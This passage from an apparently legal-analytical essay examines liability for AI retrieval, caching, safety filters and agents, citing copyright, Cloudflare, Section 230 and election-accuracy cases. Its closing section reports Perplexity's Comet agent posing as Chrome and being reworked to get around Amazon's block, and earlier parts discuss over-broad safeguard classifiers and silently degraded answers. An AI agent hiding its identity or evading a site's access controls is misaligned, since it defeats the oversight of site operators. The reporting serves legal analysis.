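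In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* (2025), Cohere asked the court to dismiss only the claims about summaries, trademarks and its responsibility for infringement by users. Judge Colleen McMahon refused. She found it plausible that some summaries had reproduced the articles' expression and structure as well as their facts. She also kept the claim that Cohere was responsible for its users' infringement, which the publishers would need if a court later decided that the users had made the copies.

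Perplexity, an AI search company, faces similar accusations. The New York Post and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, sued it in October 2024. They allege that Perplexity copies their articles into an index, then copies them again into answers that people read instead of the originals. Perplexity had advertised that users could "skip the links". In August 2025 the court in New York refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, a ruling about where it should be heard. Encyclopaedia Britannica sued Perplexity in September 2025, and the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune followed in December. Neither the Cohere ruling nor the Perplexity ruling decided who makes the copy in an answer.

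### Like Company v. Google: dolphins in Lake Balaton

The question is before the EU's highest court in a case involving Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that runs a free, ad-funded news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article.

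Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the answer. It mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins, and a special pool on the Tihany peninsula that would measure 25 by 15 metres, with a depth of 5 metres and a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. None of this was in the article. (A pool with those dimensions would hold almost 1,900 cubic metres.)

Like Company sued Google under a special EU right that lets press publishers control the online use of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. One is whether the chatbot's provider makes a reproduction when a user's instruction refers to a press article and the answer displays some of it (the Court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling*, 2025).

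According to Courthouse News, Google argued at the March 2026 hearing that its model builds text from probabilities and doesn't retrieve stored passages. That argument may work against a claim about memorised text, but it doesn't help Google much if the system has just fetched the article from the web.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, treats the technical copies made during retrieval separately from the answer, and asks separately whether the chatbot's provider carries out the acts. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the proposed rules:

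- **Access.** Retrieval may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall.
- **Wording.** Anyone may repeat the facts. An answer may infringe if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.
- **Making available.** The provider generally infringes this separate right if the chatbot's answers about a publication systematically reuse its form of expression in that way.
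- **Responsibility.** The provider answers for these uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that by putting articles online for free, publishers agree to let chatbots use them. But the dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe, according to Rijo. It contained little of the article's expression, partly because so much of the summary was invented.

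The inventions therefore helped Google, but they hurt it in the Munich case about AI Overviews, because an accusation that appeared in none of the sources was the best evidence that the text was Google's own. A company can reduce its copyright risk by having the model write everything from scratch, but this weakens any argument that the words belong to somebody else. An accurate report of the facts in new words would avoid both problems, but retrieval systems don't reliably produce one.

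Szpunar's proposed test for responsibility is more lenient than the one in the GEMA case, where LG München I treated OpenAI as the direct maker of the copies and saw no need for the additional criteria that EU courts apply to intermediaries. His phrase about credible and effective measures closely resembles what the Court of Justice asked of platforms in *YouTube and Cyando*. A provider could therefore escape responsibility for an occasional copied passage if it had good safeguards against copying. It would have more trouble if its product depended on giving people the substance and style of news articles without their having to visit the publisher.

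The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations and will rule later.

### The prompt against the process

The system's answer depends on both the user's prompt and the operator's index, ranking and model, so each side can point to a real cause. Causation therefore can't settle the dispute, and it is better to ask who chose the work that the system copied.

On that question the operator has a poor defence if the user asked something general. When an employee asks whether a haulier is solvent and the answer draws on a trade-news article, the system, not the employee, selected that article, using a ranking that somebody designed. By contrast, a user who pastes an entire article into a chat window and asks for a tidier version has supplied the work, much as Erlich did. The Balaton prompt falls in between, because it named the site and described the article. Under *Cablevision*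 that would help Google, but only for the input copy and the answer, and Google's model would still determine how much of the original wording to keep.

Operators can object that nobody on their staff chose the article either. *Cablevision* gives them some support, since choosing channels did not make the company responsible for copies of particular programmes. But Cablevision's customers chose the programmes, whereas a retrieval system selects articles for its users, which is largely what they want from it. If a company could avoid being the maker of a copy by leaving the selection to software, it would be responsible for less as its system did more of the work.

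The courts could refer to a single operator because OpenAI and Google each ran most of the process. In the supplier check, the search company made the index copy before the employee asked anything. The software vendor's orchestrator put the article into the model's input, and the vendor's interface displayed the answer. If the answer repeated three paragraphs of the article, the trade-news site might have claims against both the search company and the vendor, over different copies. The model developer's position is less clear. It did not choose the article, but how it trained the model affects how readily the model repeats text in its input.

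## Caching: rulings on Cloudflare and Quad9, applied to AI caches

The gateway company in the supplier check also makes copies, because its response cache stores the assistant's answers. No court has ruled on whether the caching safe harbours cover a response cache or any other cache inside an AI system. The closest rulings concern domain name resolvers and content delivery networks, which help people reach websites. Copyright owners sued the companies behind these services, usually because they couldn't find or stop the people running the websites.

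### How a resolver and a delivery network work

When someone types a website's name, a domain name resolver looks up the site's numerical IP address and sends it back. The browser then contacts that address directly, so the page never passes through the resolver.

A content delivery network (CDN), such as Cloudflare's worldwide network, delivers the page itself. When a website signs up with Cloudflare, its visitors' requests go to a nearby Cloudflare server. If that server has a copy of the requested file, it sends the copy. Otherwise it fetches the file from the website's own machine, the origin server, passes it on and usually keeps a copy for the next visitor. Because the traffic goes through Cloudflare, the network can also block attacks, and anyone who looks up the website's IP address finds Cloudflare's instead of the operator's.

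### Quad9 and the Evanescence album

In 2021, Quad9, a resolver run by a Swiss foundation, let users look up a website that linked to illegal copies of the Evanescence album *The Bitter Truth*. Sony Music sued the foundation in Germany. On 1 March 2023, Leipzig Regional Court ordered it to stop translating the site's name into an IP address, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. According to Quad9's summary of the proceedings (2023), the court thought that the resolver played a "central role", and that contributing to access in this way was enough to make Quad9 liable as a direct infringer.

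Later that year the appeal court, Oberlandesgericht Dresden (2023), reversed the decision. It agreed that the resolver had helped cause the access, since a user who doesn't know a site's IP address can't open it without a lookup. The deciding fact was that Quad9 neither stored nor transmitted the album. It passed on only a domain name and an IP address, which put it further from the infringement than an internet access company, whose cables carry the illegal files. The judges held that Quad9 was a conduit, which keeps its protection even after a complaint. They didn't think that Quad9's voluntary filtering of malicious software made its role active.

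Sony had asked, as a fallback, for a blocking order, which German law allows only if a copyright owner has no other remedy. Sony had sent the website's Lithuanian hosting company a warning by email and got no reply. The judges thought Sony should have taken the company to court before turning to Quad9.

### Cloudflare in Cologne

The Cologne Higher Regional Court had decided a similar case on 3 November 2023. Cloudflare had provided both a resolver and a CDN for a website that linked to an album by the German singer Sarah Connor but did not host it, as IPKat's *Cloudflare liable for copyright infringement by providing CDN services* (2024) explains. The court rejected Universal Music's claim over the resolver but held Cloudflare liable for the CDN. Cloudflare welcomed the resolver ruling in *Latest copyright decision in Germany rejects blocking through global DNS resolvers* (2023).

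Germany's Federal Court of Justice sets out the Cologne court's reasoning in *Content Delivery Network* (2025). Visitors could reach the download links only through Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare hid the site's IP address and refused to disclose it to Universal, even during court proceedings. It also kept serving the site for eight months after Universal's first warning, although its terms allowed it to threaten the operator with termination. Those eight months of inaction were decisive because the Cologne judges took their test from *YouTube and Cyando*, under which a platform can become a direct infringer if it doesn't act promptly on a specific notice.

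The Cologne court refused Cloudflare the caching safe harbour, which protects only temporary copies, partly because of how long Cloudflare could store files. Typical storage times ranged from zero to two hours, but a website's operator could set a year or more for files that don't change. The judges also objected that Cloudflare advertised its network as making websites safer as well as faster, and that its terms let it alter parts of its customers' content.

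The Federal Court of Justice wasn't convinced and leaned towards treating the CDN as a caching service. It would compare Cloudflare's storage times with what is usual for such networks rather than apply a fixed limit. It also thought the safe harbour allows both copies that make transmission safer and technical changes that leave the information intact.

This classification matters because a warning letter from a copyright owner can oblige a host to act, but not a caching service. A caching service can wait until it learns that the original is gone or that a court or authority has ordered removal. On 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether the *YouTube* test applies to a CDN at all. It also asked whether a website that only links to music makes that music available. If it doesn't, the website may not have committed an infringement that Cloudflare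 could take part in. The German judges expect that courts can issue injunctions against caching services in any case.

### Wedding dresses and manga

Two makers of wedding dresses sued Cloudflare in California because it served websites that used their photographs to sell counterfeits. Whenever they got one site shut down, another replaced it. They accused Cloudflare of contributory infringement, which requires knowledge of somebody else's copyright infringement and either a material contribution to it or encouragement of it. (The Section 230 test of a similar name doesn't apply to copyright.)

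In *Mon Cheri Bridals v. Cloudflare* (2021), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Cloudflare without a trial because he found no material contribution to the infringement. If Cloudflare deleted a photograph from its cache, visitors could still see it on the origin server. The judge gave this more weight than the fact that Cloudflare stored copies. The dressmakers also had no evidence that faster pages led to significantly more infringement, apart from Cloudflare's advertising.

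Judge Chhabria thought that hiding a website's host might materially contribute to infringement if it made infringement harder to report. But both sides agreed that Cloudflare told complainants who the host was and forwarded their complaints. He did not rule on the caching safe harbour.

Four Japanese publishers had better evidence when they sued Cloudflare over two pirate sites with more than 4,000 manga titles and, at their peak, over 300 million combined visits a month. On 19 November 2025 the Tokyo District Court ordered Cloudflare to pay about 500 million yen (3.3 million dollars), according to Shueisha's *Victory Against Cloudflare, Inc.* (2025).

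The court did not regard Cloudflare as the party that transmitted the manga, even when the pages came from its cache. According to *クラウドフレア訴訟の概要* (2026), by Hajime Idei, a lawyer for the publishers, the court reasoned that the sites' operators had put the manga on the origin servers and set up delivery through Cloudflare, so they counted as having recorded the cached copies too. Cloudflare was liable for aiding the operators. Its caches answered 95% to 99% of requests, which took most of the load off the origin servers. It had also failed to check who its customers were. When a US court ordered it to disclose their details, the only addresses it produced were the country name Vietnam and the address of an unrelated beer warehouse.

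Ebata (2026), in *“Don’t Aid pirates”*, treats the missing identity checks as the basis of the ruling and doubts that the ruling automatically extends to networks that perform such checks. But the court also relied on Cloudflare's knowledge and its ability to stop. It held that Cloudflare should have ended its service within a month of each publisher's notice. Matsuo (2026), in *クラウドフレア事件*, suggests that Cloudflare may have hesitated because it could cut off only a whole site, not four titles. The court thought cutting off the whole site was justified because the other manga on it encouraged the infringement and the operators could still deliver everything from their own servers.

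In California, the possibility that the origin server could deliver the files without the cache had helped Cloudflare, because the cache would then contribute little. The evidence in Tokyo showed that the origin server handled only one request in twenty and so couldn't easily take over the rest, whereas the dressmakers in the California case had no such figures. Cloudflare has reportedly appealed against the Tokyo judgment, according to Oh-Ebashi's *知的財産ニュースレター* (2026).

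### Page caches, prefix caches and response caches

An AI system can contain three caches that do quite different things:

- **A page cache** keeps copies of source pages, so that the system needn't download them again for the next question.
- **A prefix cache** saves computation. To process its input, a model turns the text into long lists of numbers. The cache keeps these numbers for the beginning of an input, such as the system instructions or a long contract. If another input begins with exactly the same text, the model skips that part of the calculation, but it still writes a new answer.
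- **A response cache** keeps the finished answer and returns it without running the model.

Lawmakers wrote the caching conditions for copies of a file that still exists elsewhere. Three of the conditions fit the AI caches as follows.

| Cache | No alteration | Updating | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page cache | Met if it keeps whole pages, doubtful if it keeps only extracts | Met if it follows the expiry times that websites set | Met if it deletes a page on learning that the original is gone |
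| Prefix cache | It turns text into numbers, but no user receives them | A changed page changes the input, so the old numbers no longer match | Once a page is out of the input, the system has no use for its numbers |
| Response cache | It returns the stored answer unchanged | The answer doesn't expire when its sources change, unless somebody builds that in | The answer has no original that anyone could remove |

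Besides these conditions, Article 5 of the DSA requires that the information come from a user of the service and be stored only for its transmission.

The search company's page cache may not meet either requirement. Websites sign up to have Cloudflare deliver their files, but they usually don't sign up to have a search company store them. The stored page also goes to a model, which writes something different. A page cache may therefore fall outside the safe harbour even if its operator follows every updating rule.

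A prefix cache doesn't fit Article 5 either, but its operator needs little protection. Without the cache, the model would be just as likely to write the same answer, but it would be slower and cost more. A false statement would come from the input or the model. A copyright owner could still argue that the stored numbers are a copy of its text. Idei explains that the Tokyo court refused Cloudflare an exception for copies incidental to computer use because people read the cached manga. That reason doesn't apply to a prefix cache, since nobody reads the stored numbers.

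The response cache has the best claim to the safe harbour if a separate gateway company runs it. The software vendor supplies answers to that company much as a website supplies files to Cloudflare, and a gateway that reuses an answer only for an identical request delivers what the user asked for. A vendor that caches its own answers has a weaker claim, because a court that followed the Munich ruling on AI Overviews would treat those answers as the vendor's own statements.

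If the gateway company counted as a caching service, however, it could leave Monday's outdated answer in place until a court or authority ordered its removal, even if the haulier had told it on Wednesday that the answer was false. That would be odd, because deleting the answer would have helped, unlike deleting a photograph from Cloudflare's cache. The employee whose question bypassed the cache got a corrected answer.

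A court could avoid this by treating the gateway company as a host, which has to act on a well-founded complaint. But the Federal Court of Justice refused to treat Cloudflare's CDN as a host because it didn't store information indefinitely, and Cloudflare's AI gateway keeps answers for a month at most. A court could instead follow the Tokyo approach. The vendor would then count as delivering the answers, because it switched the cache on and chose how long to keep them, and the gateway company might be liable for aiding if it ignored a complaint for too long.

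### When the cache matches by meaning

Suppose the haulier is called Velden Haulage and the insolvent firm is called Velden Freight. An employee asks, "Is Velden Freight insolvent?" The assistant correctly replies, "Yes, the company filed for insolvency in March," and the cache stores the question and answer. The next day a colleague asks, "Is Velden Haulage insolvent?"

A cache that matches by meaning first turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings are supposed to get vectors that point in similar directions. The cache then measures how close the directions of two vectors **a** and **b** are:

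similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. If the result reaches a threshold, the cache returns the stored answer. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but each vector below has three invented ones. Each has a length of 9, so the denominator is always 81.

| Question | Vector | Similarity to the stored question |
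|---|---|---|
| Is Velden Freight insolvent? (stored) | (8, 4, 1) | 81/81 = 1 |
| Is Velden Haulage insolvent? | (7, 4, 4) | 76/81 ≈ 0.94 |
| Has Velden Freight gone bust? | (8, 1, 4) | 72/81 ≈ 0.89 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the colleague reads that "the company" filed for insolvency and takes this to mean Velden Haulage, while the cache finds no match for the reworded question about Velden Freight. A threshold of 0.95 would reject both questions, and one of 0.85 would accept both. No threshold handles both questions correctly, because changing one name can move the vector less than changing the wording. These numbers are invented, but similarity alone failed in the same way in the experiment by Mansoor and colleagues.

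The cache gives the colleague the stored answer unchanged, so it technically meets the condition on alteration. But the statement became false when the cache returned it in response to a question about another company. A CDN delivers the file a visitor requests and never substitutes a similar one. Article 5 protects copies that speed up delivery of what users request, and the colleague had not asked about Velden Freight.

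The gateway company could reply that its software made the match and that ordinary caches select things too. The Cologne court described a proxy cache's automatic decisions about which files to keep, and for how long, as the operator's advance selection in the form of algorithms, but it didn't think this alone deprived an operator of the safe harbour. Matching by meaning is different because a similarity threshold affects which statement a person reads, not just how quickly a file arrives, and so involves a choice of content. It could also count as an active role, which the Federal Court of Justice notes rules out protection for every kind of intermediary.

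In the United States, the haulier's defamation claim would depend on Section 230. The gateway company could point out that the words came from somebody else. The haulier could answer that the match created the libel, much as the editor did by deleting "not" in the Ninth Circuit's example.

But the gateway company may not have set the threshold. In Microsoft's service the customer sets it, and in the supplier check the customer would be the software vendor. No court has decided whether setting a threshold counts as selecting information, or which of the two companies would be responsible for the result. Either might have trouble explaining why it relied on similarity alone, because an added check on names caught most of the false matches in Mansoor and colleagues' experiment.

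## Security filters: from blocking software to AI safeguards

In the Quad9 case, the Dresden judges did not hold the resolver's filtering of malicious software against it. But filters can draw complaints both from people hurt by a message that got through and from the owners of blocked material. Congress passed Section 230 partly to undo *Prodigy*, where a complaint about missed posts had succeeded. Subsection (c)(2) gives companies immunity for blocking objectionable material.

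### Blocking a competitor's software

Kaspersky, which makes security software, classified Zango's programs as adware. According to Goldman's *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)*, Kaspersky's product allegedly interfered with customers' ability to download and use Zango's software. In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (2009), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that Kaspersky had won without a trial. According to MSK's *Ninth Circuit Extends Good Samaritan Immunity Under the Communications Decency Act* (2009), the decision extended this immunity from companies that filter to companies that provide filtering tools.

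Judge Fisher agreed with the result but worried that, in future cases, a company with such broad immunity might block material to hurt a competitor, or at its "malicious whim". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit restricts immunity for filtering objectionable content* quotes two limits Fisher had in mind, either a narrower reading of "otherwise objectionable" or a requirement that blocking be consistent with the user's choice.

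The next case came ten years later and involved Malwarebytes and Enigma, which sell competing security software. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that, in its view, users did not seem to like. Tushnet (2019), in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, quotes the allegation that Malwarebytes' software immediately began flagging Enigma's two most popular products, RegHunter and SpyHunter. Enigma said that its programs were legitimate and that it had lost customers.

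In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover software that a company objects to for anticompetitive reasons. Enigma's allegations of such a motive were enough for the suit to proceed. The dissenting judge objected that the statute contains no such limit, as Tushnet (2020) reports in a second post under the same title. The court's original opinion had also said that blocking couldn't depend on who supplied the content. The judges sensibly removed that language in December 2019, since a security company may have good reason to block everything from a known source of malicious software.

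Malwarebytes won in the district court anyway, with a dismissal on the merits after two more years of litigation (Goldman, 2021, *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help*). In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived part of the suit because it thought that calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" could be a statement of fact. A warning label is the security company's own statement, so attaching one carries a risk that the company avoids by blocking silently.

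*Enigma* limits a filter company's motives for blocking but does not require the blocking to be accurate. Suppose the filter company in the supplier check also sells credit reports, and its filter keeps a rival's reports out of the assistant's input. The rival could use *Enigma* to overcome the immunity defence. If the filter company had no competing product and had just tested its filter badly, it would probably stay immune.

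### Voluntary checks and automated moderators

EU law protects screening with a different rule. Under Article 7 of the DSA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 7 DSA*, providers don't lose the safe harbours "solely because" they look for illegal content and remove it, as long as they do so "in good faith and in a diligent manner". The word "solely" limits the rule to screening, so a provider that helped to write the content still loses protection for that reason, however well it screens.

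Screening can also give a host the knowledge that ends its protection. The act's recitals list a provider's own investigations among the ways it can learn of illegal content, so a host that finds an unlawful item and leaves it up is worse off than one that never looked. Under the recitals, diligence includes a standard that Section 230 lacks: providers that use automated tools should take reasonable steps to make them reliable enough to keep errors to a minimum.

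Article 7 only preserves the safe harbours for content that remains, so it gives no defence against a person whose lawful content the provider wrongly removes. It also protects voluntary checks only when they target illegal content. Many AI safeguards block lawful but dangerous material, such as an explanation of how to exploit a software flaw, and Article 7 does not clearly cover them.

A US court has already considered moderation by AI. Jeremy Ryan sued X after it suspended seven of his accounts without warning. X had allegedly used an AI system to choose an account for suspension (Morrison Foerster, 2025). On 9 December 2024, in *Ryan v. X Corp.*, Judge William Orrick held that Section 230 barred most of the suit. He rejected the argument that a platform loses immunity when it moderates with generative AI (Bloomberg Law, *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says*,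 2024). In *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230*, Goldman calls this part of the case "surprisingly easy".

The argument had some support in Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about free speech. She wondered at what point an algorithm that removes "hateful" content stops carrying out a human editorial choice. According to Crowell & Moring, Orrick noted that the majority had not addressed the issue.

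*Ryan* is in tension with *Bouck*, where Meta's automated review of advertisements helped the investors argue that Meta knew about the fraud. The difference may be that Ryan complained about what X had taken down, while the investors complained about what Meta had approved. X also added nothing to Ryan's posts, so the ruling offers little help to a company whose filter changes the text that users read.

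### What a safeguard does to an answer

Most AI safeguards start with a classifier that flags a request or a draft answer, and the legal risk depends largely on what happens after the flag.

| Safeguard | What the software does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Withholds the whole answer | No answer, with or without an explanation |
| Redaction | Masks or deletes particular items | The remaining text, which may now mean something else |
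| Rewriting | Replaces wording in the request or the answer | Words that neither the user nor the model chose |
| Rerouting | Sends the request to another model | A complete answer from a different model |
| Added text | Puts instructions in the input or a notice beside the output | An answer with a different emphasis, or a link to another source |

A visible refusal makes no claim about anybody. Redaction is also fairly safe if it leaves a visible gap, because a reader who sees "[NUMBER REMOVED]" knows something is missing. The filter in the deleted-sentence variant left no gap, so the employee had no reason to suspect that the answer had contained a caveat.

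The filter company in that case could invoke Section 230(c)(2), since deleting a sentence restricts access to it. It would first have to argue that a registration number is "otherwise objectionable". The haulier would reply that it is suing over the accusation the employee read, and nobody restricted access to that. The reply is strong because the subsection protects the decision to withhold something and doesn't make whatever remains lawful.

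Rewriting is harder to defend as filtering. A filter that replaces company names with a generic tag can make two companies indistinguishable to the model, and one that softens "is insolvent" to "has had financial difficulties" creates a new statement about the haulier.

### Fable 5 and its substitute

Rerouting became common in 2026. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happens, and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal.

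The classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic admitted that it had tuned them cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests. It sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose, so a chemist would get answers from the substitute model much more often than the average user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected fewer such cases over time. Some users had already complained that earlier filters blocked too much, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

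Rerouting withholds one answer and supplies another. Suppose an employee asks about a haulier that carries industrial chemicals, a classifier flags the question, and the weaker model confuses the haulier with an insolvent firm. Section 230(c)(2) might protect the decision to withhold the stronger model's answer, but the false sentence is in the weaker model's answer. Anthropic develops both models, so it could hardly blame the weaker one. If a vendor had bought the two models from different developers and the classifier from a third company, the haulier would find it harder to identify who was responsible.

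Telling users that a weaker model has answered matters because they can then check the answer more carefully. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that on 11 June Anthropic reversed an "invisible safeguard policy" under which flagged requests silently received worse answers. This report is weak evidence, and Anthropic's launch post had already promised that users would see when the model was switched. But if a company did degrade answers without notice, it would struggle to defend this as ordinary filtering, because users would assume each answer was the model's best.

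The distillation classifier comes closest to *Enigma* because it works against competitors. Anthropic also gives a safety reason, that a rival that copied Fable's abilities might release them without safeguards. A court that accepted both motives would have to decide how much the competitive one matters. But the rival would first need a legal claim, and a customer who gets weaker answers has little to rely on except its contract. Enigma had a more serious complaint, that Malwarebytes had blocked its products on other people's computers.

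Rerouting also depends on how a customer reaches the model. Anthropic switches models automatically in its own apps, including for the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Developers who build products through its API, the interface their software uses to call the model, have to set up the switch themselves. Otherwise their software receives a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error, with a code for the reason. Even a refusal without rerouting can mislead users if the software presents it badly. For example, a vendor's software that ignores the code might show an empty report on a supplier, which an employee could read as "no problems found".

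### Which Claude answered the voters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products with questions voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong about a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's.

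Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's November 2026 article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface.

The two interfaces differ. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes instructions on political neutrality that accompany every conversation on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, and a banner that sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Neither would correct a wrong deadline, because the instructions concern opinions and the banner leaves the mistake on the screen next to the link.

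Current information would help more. In Anthropic's tests in April, two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company announced in mid-October that Claude would also draw on official voting data from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote. Some of the October answers may predate that change. But if the web results were comparable, missing safeguards explain little of the error rate.

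Whether the testers chose the right product depends on whose answers they wanted to measure. Claude.ai is the obvious choice for a study of what Anthropic tells voters directly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. That figure excludes people who used another company's assistant built on Claude, and a test through the developer interface may better reflect the answers they received. Evaluators of Fable 5 face the same choice. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lets them name a fallback model, so a score may describe Fable alone or Fable together with the fallback.

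Anthropic had known for some time about the gap between the safeguards on its chatbot and those on its API. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that during the 2024 campaign the company said its election safeguards would reach the chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API later. In *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a Proof News reporter asked an early version of Claude whether climate change is a hoax. The chatbot firmly rejected the idea, while the API answered that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides".

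Anthropic's terms made developers responsible for evaluating whether the API's outputs were appropriate for their use. That is a reasonable starting point, because a developer knows whether it is building an election guide or a recipe app, and can add search or official data. But the terms don't bind a voter who never agreed to them, and a developer can't replace a safeguard it doesn't know is missing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher interviewed by Proof News, proposed that AI companies at least list the protections they apply and the ones they leave to developers. On Claude.ai, Anthropic controls both the model and the safeguards, so there is little question about who is responsible for them.

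### Mistakes by honest filters

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when misuse is rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimated that about 0.002% of conversations broke its election rules, which would be only five in its sample of 250,000. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations. In a million conversations, 20 break the rules and 999,980 don't, so

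share of flags that are mistakes = (0.001 × 999,980) / (0.001 × 999,980 + 0.99 × 20) ≈ 98%.

The classifier stops nearly all the misuse, along with about 1,000 harmless conversations. If each wrongly blocked conversation could lead to a lawsuit, many companies would switch the filter off. Goldman made this kind of argument against the *Enigma* ruling in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous*, predicting that the ruling would "paralyze" security companies' decisions. The two years of extra litigation before the 2021 dismissal support the point about legal costs, but they don't show that any company filtered less.

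Complete immunity has the opposite problem, because it gives a company no legal reason to reduce the 1,000 mistakes. Customers can still apply some pressure. A chemist who keeps getting the weaker model can complain or switch providers, so Anthropic has good commercial reasons to listen. But in the supplier check, the haulier isn't anyone's customer and doesn't see the answer that harms it.

Immunity is therefore easier to justify for withholding an answer than for altering one. Someone who gets a refusal knows it and can look elsewhere, so the harm is usually limited, but someone who reads an altered answer has no warning that it was changed. Holding the company liable for alterations also needn't discourage filtering much, since it can protect itself by withholding the whole answer or showing where text was removed.

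In the deleted-sentence variant, that would put more of the responsibility on whoever decided to remove whole sentences without marking the deletion. If the software vendor chose this setting from several that the filter company offered, the filter company has a fair argument that it only supplied a tool, as Kaspersky did. The argument is much weaker if unmarked deletion was the only option or the default, and the filter company never warned the vendor that deleting sentences could change an answer's meaning.

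## Tool calls: Amazon's suit against Perplexity's shopping agent

Unlike a filter, which changes what a user reads, a tool call can spend the user's money or end a contract. In August 2026, a US appeals court became the first to apply federal computer-crime law to an AI agent, in Amazon's suit against Perplexity. Perplexity is an AI search company that several publishers are suing for copyright infringement. Its web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can find products on Amazon and buy them through the customer's account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out.

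### How Comet uses a customer's login

Comet looks like a single program, but McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, a filing in support of Perplexity, describe three parts. An ordinary browser and the Assistant run on the customer's computer, while the AI systems that decide what the Assistant should do run on Perplexity's servers. A purchase goes roughly like this:

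| Step | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| The customer logs in to Amazon, and Comet stores the password | Customer's computer |
| Amazon sends back a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the customer on later visits | Amazon's servers, then the customer's computer |
| The customer tells the Assistant what to find or buy | Customer's computer |
| The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them off with the customer's instruction | Customer's computer, then Perplexity's servers |
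| Perplexity's AI works out the next action and sends it back | Perplexity's servers |
| The Assistant carries out the action in the browser, which sends Amazon a request with the cookie attached | Customer's computer |

The last three steps repeat until the Assistant has finished. According to this account, Perplexity's computers determine each action on Amazon's site but never contact Amazon's computers.

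The password stays on the customer's machine, but information from the customer's account pages may leave it. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Comet routes private account information to Perplexity's servers. McSherry and colleagues answer that most Amazon pages are public, but accept that Comet can reach private details, such as past purchases, on pages that the customer or the Assistant has opened.

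Amazon also complains that Perplexity's agent hid its identity. A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a short text called the user-agent string. According to the complaint, which PPC Land describes, Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not tell the agent from a person. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site.

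### From "Buy with Pro" to a lawsuit

The dispute began before Comet existed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) writes that in November 2024 Perplexity offered "Buy with Pro", which ordered goods for people through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers might have trouble returning goods bought through someone else's account. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached a deal.

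In August 2025 Amazon detected Comet, and Perplexity refused to make the agent identify itself. Amazon blocked the agent. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got around the block.

The change of design strengthened Perplexity's legal position. With "Buy with Pro", Perplexity was Amazon's customer, so it could hardly have argued that someone else was using the site. Comet works inside the shopper's account, which let Perplexity argue that the shopper, not Perplexity, was visiting Amazon.

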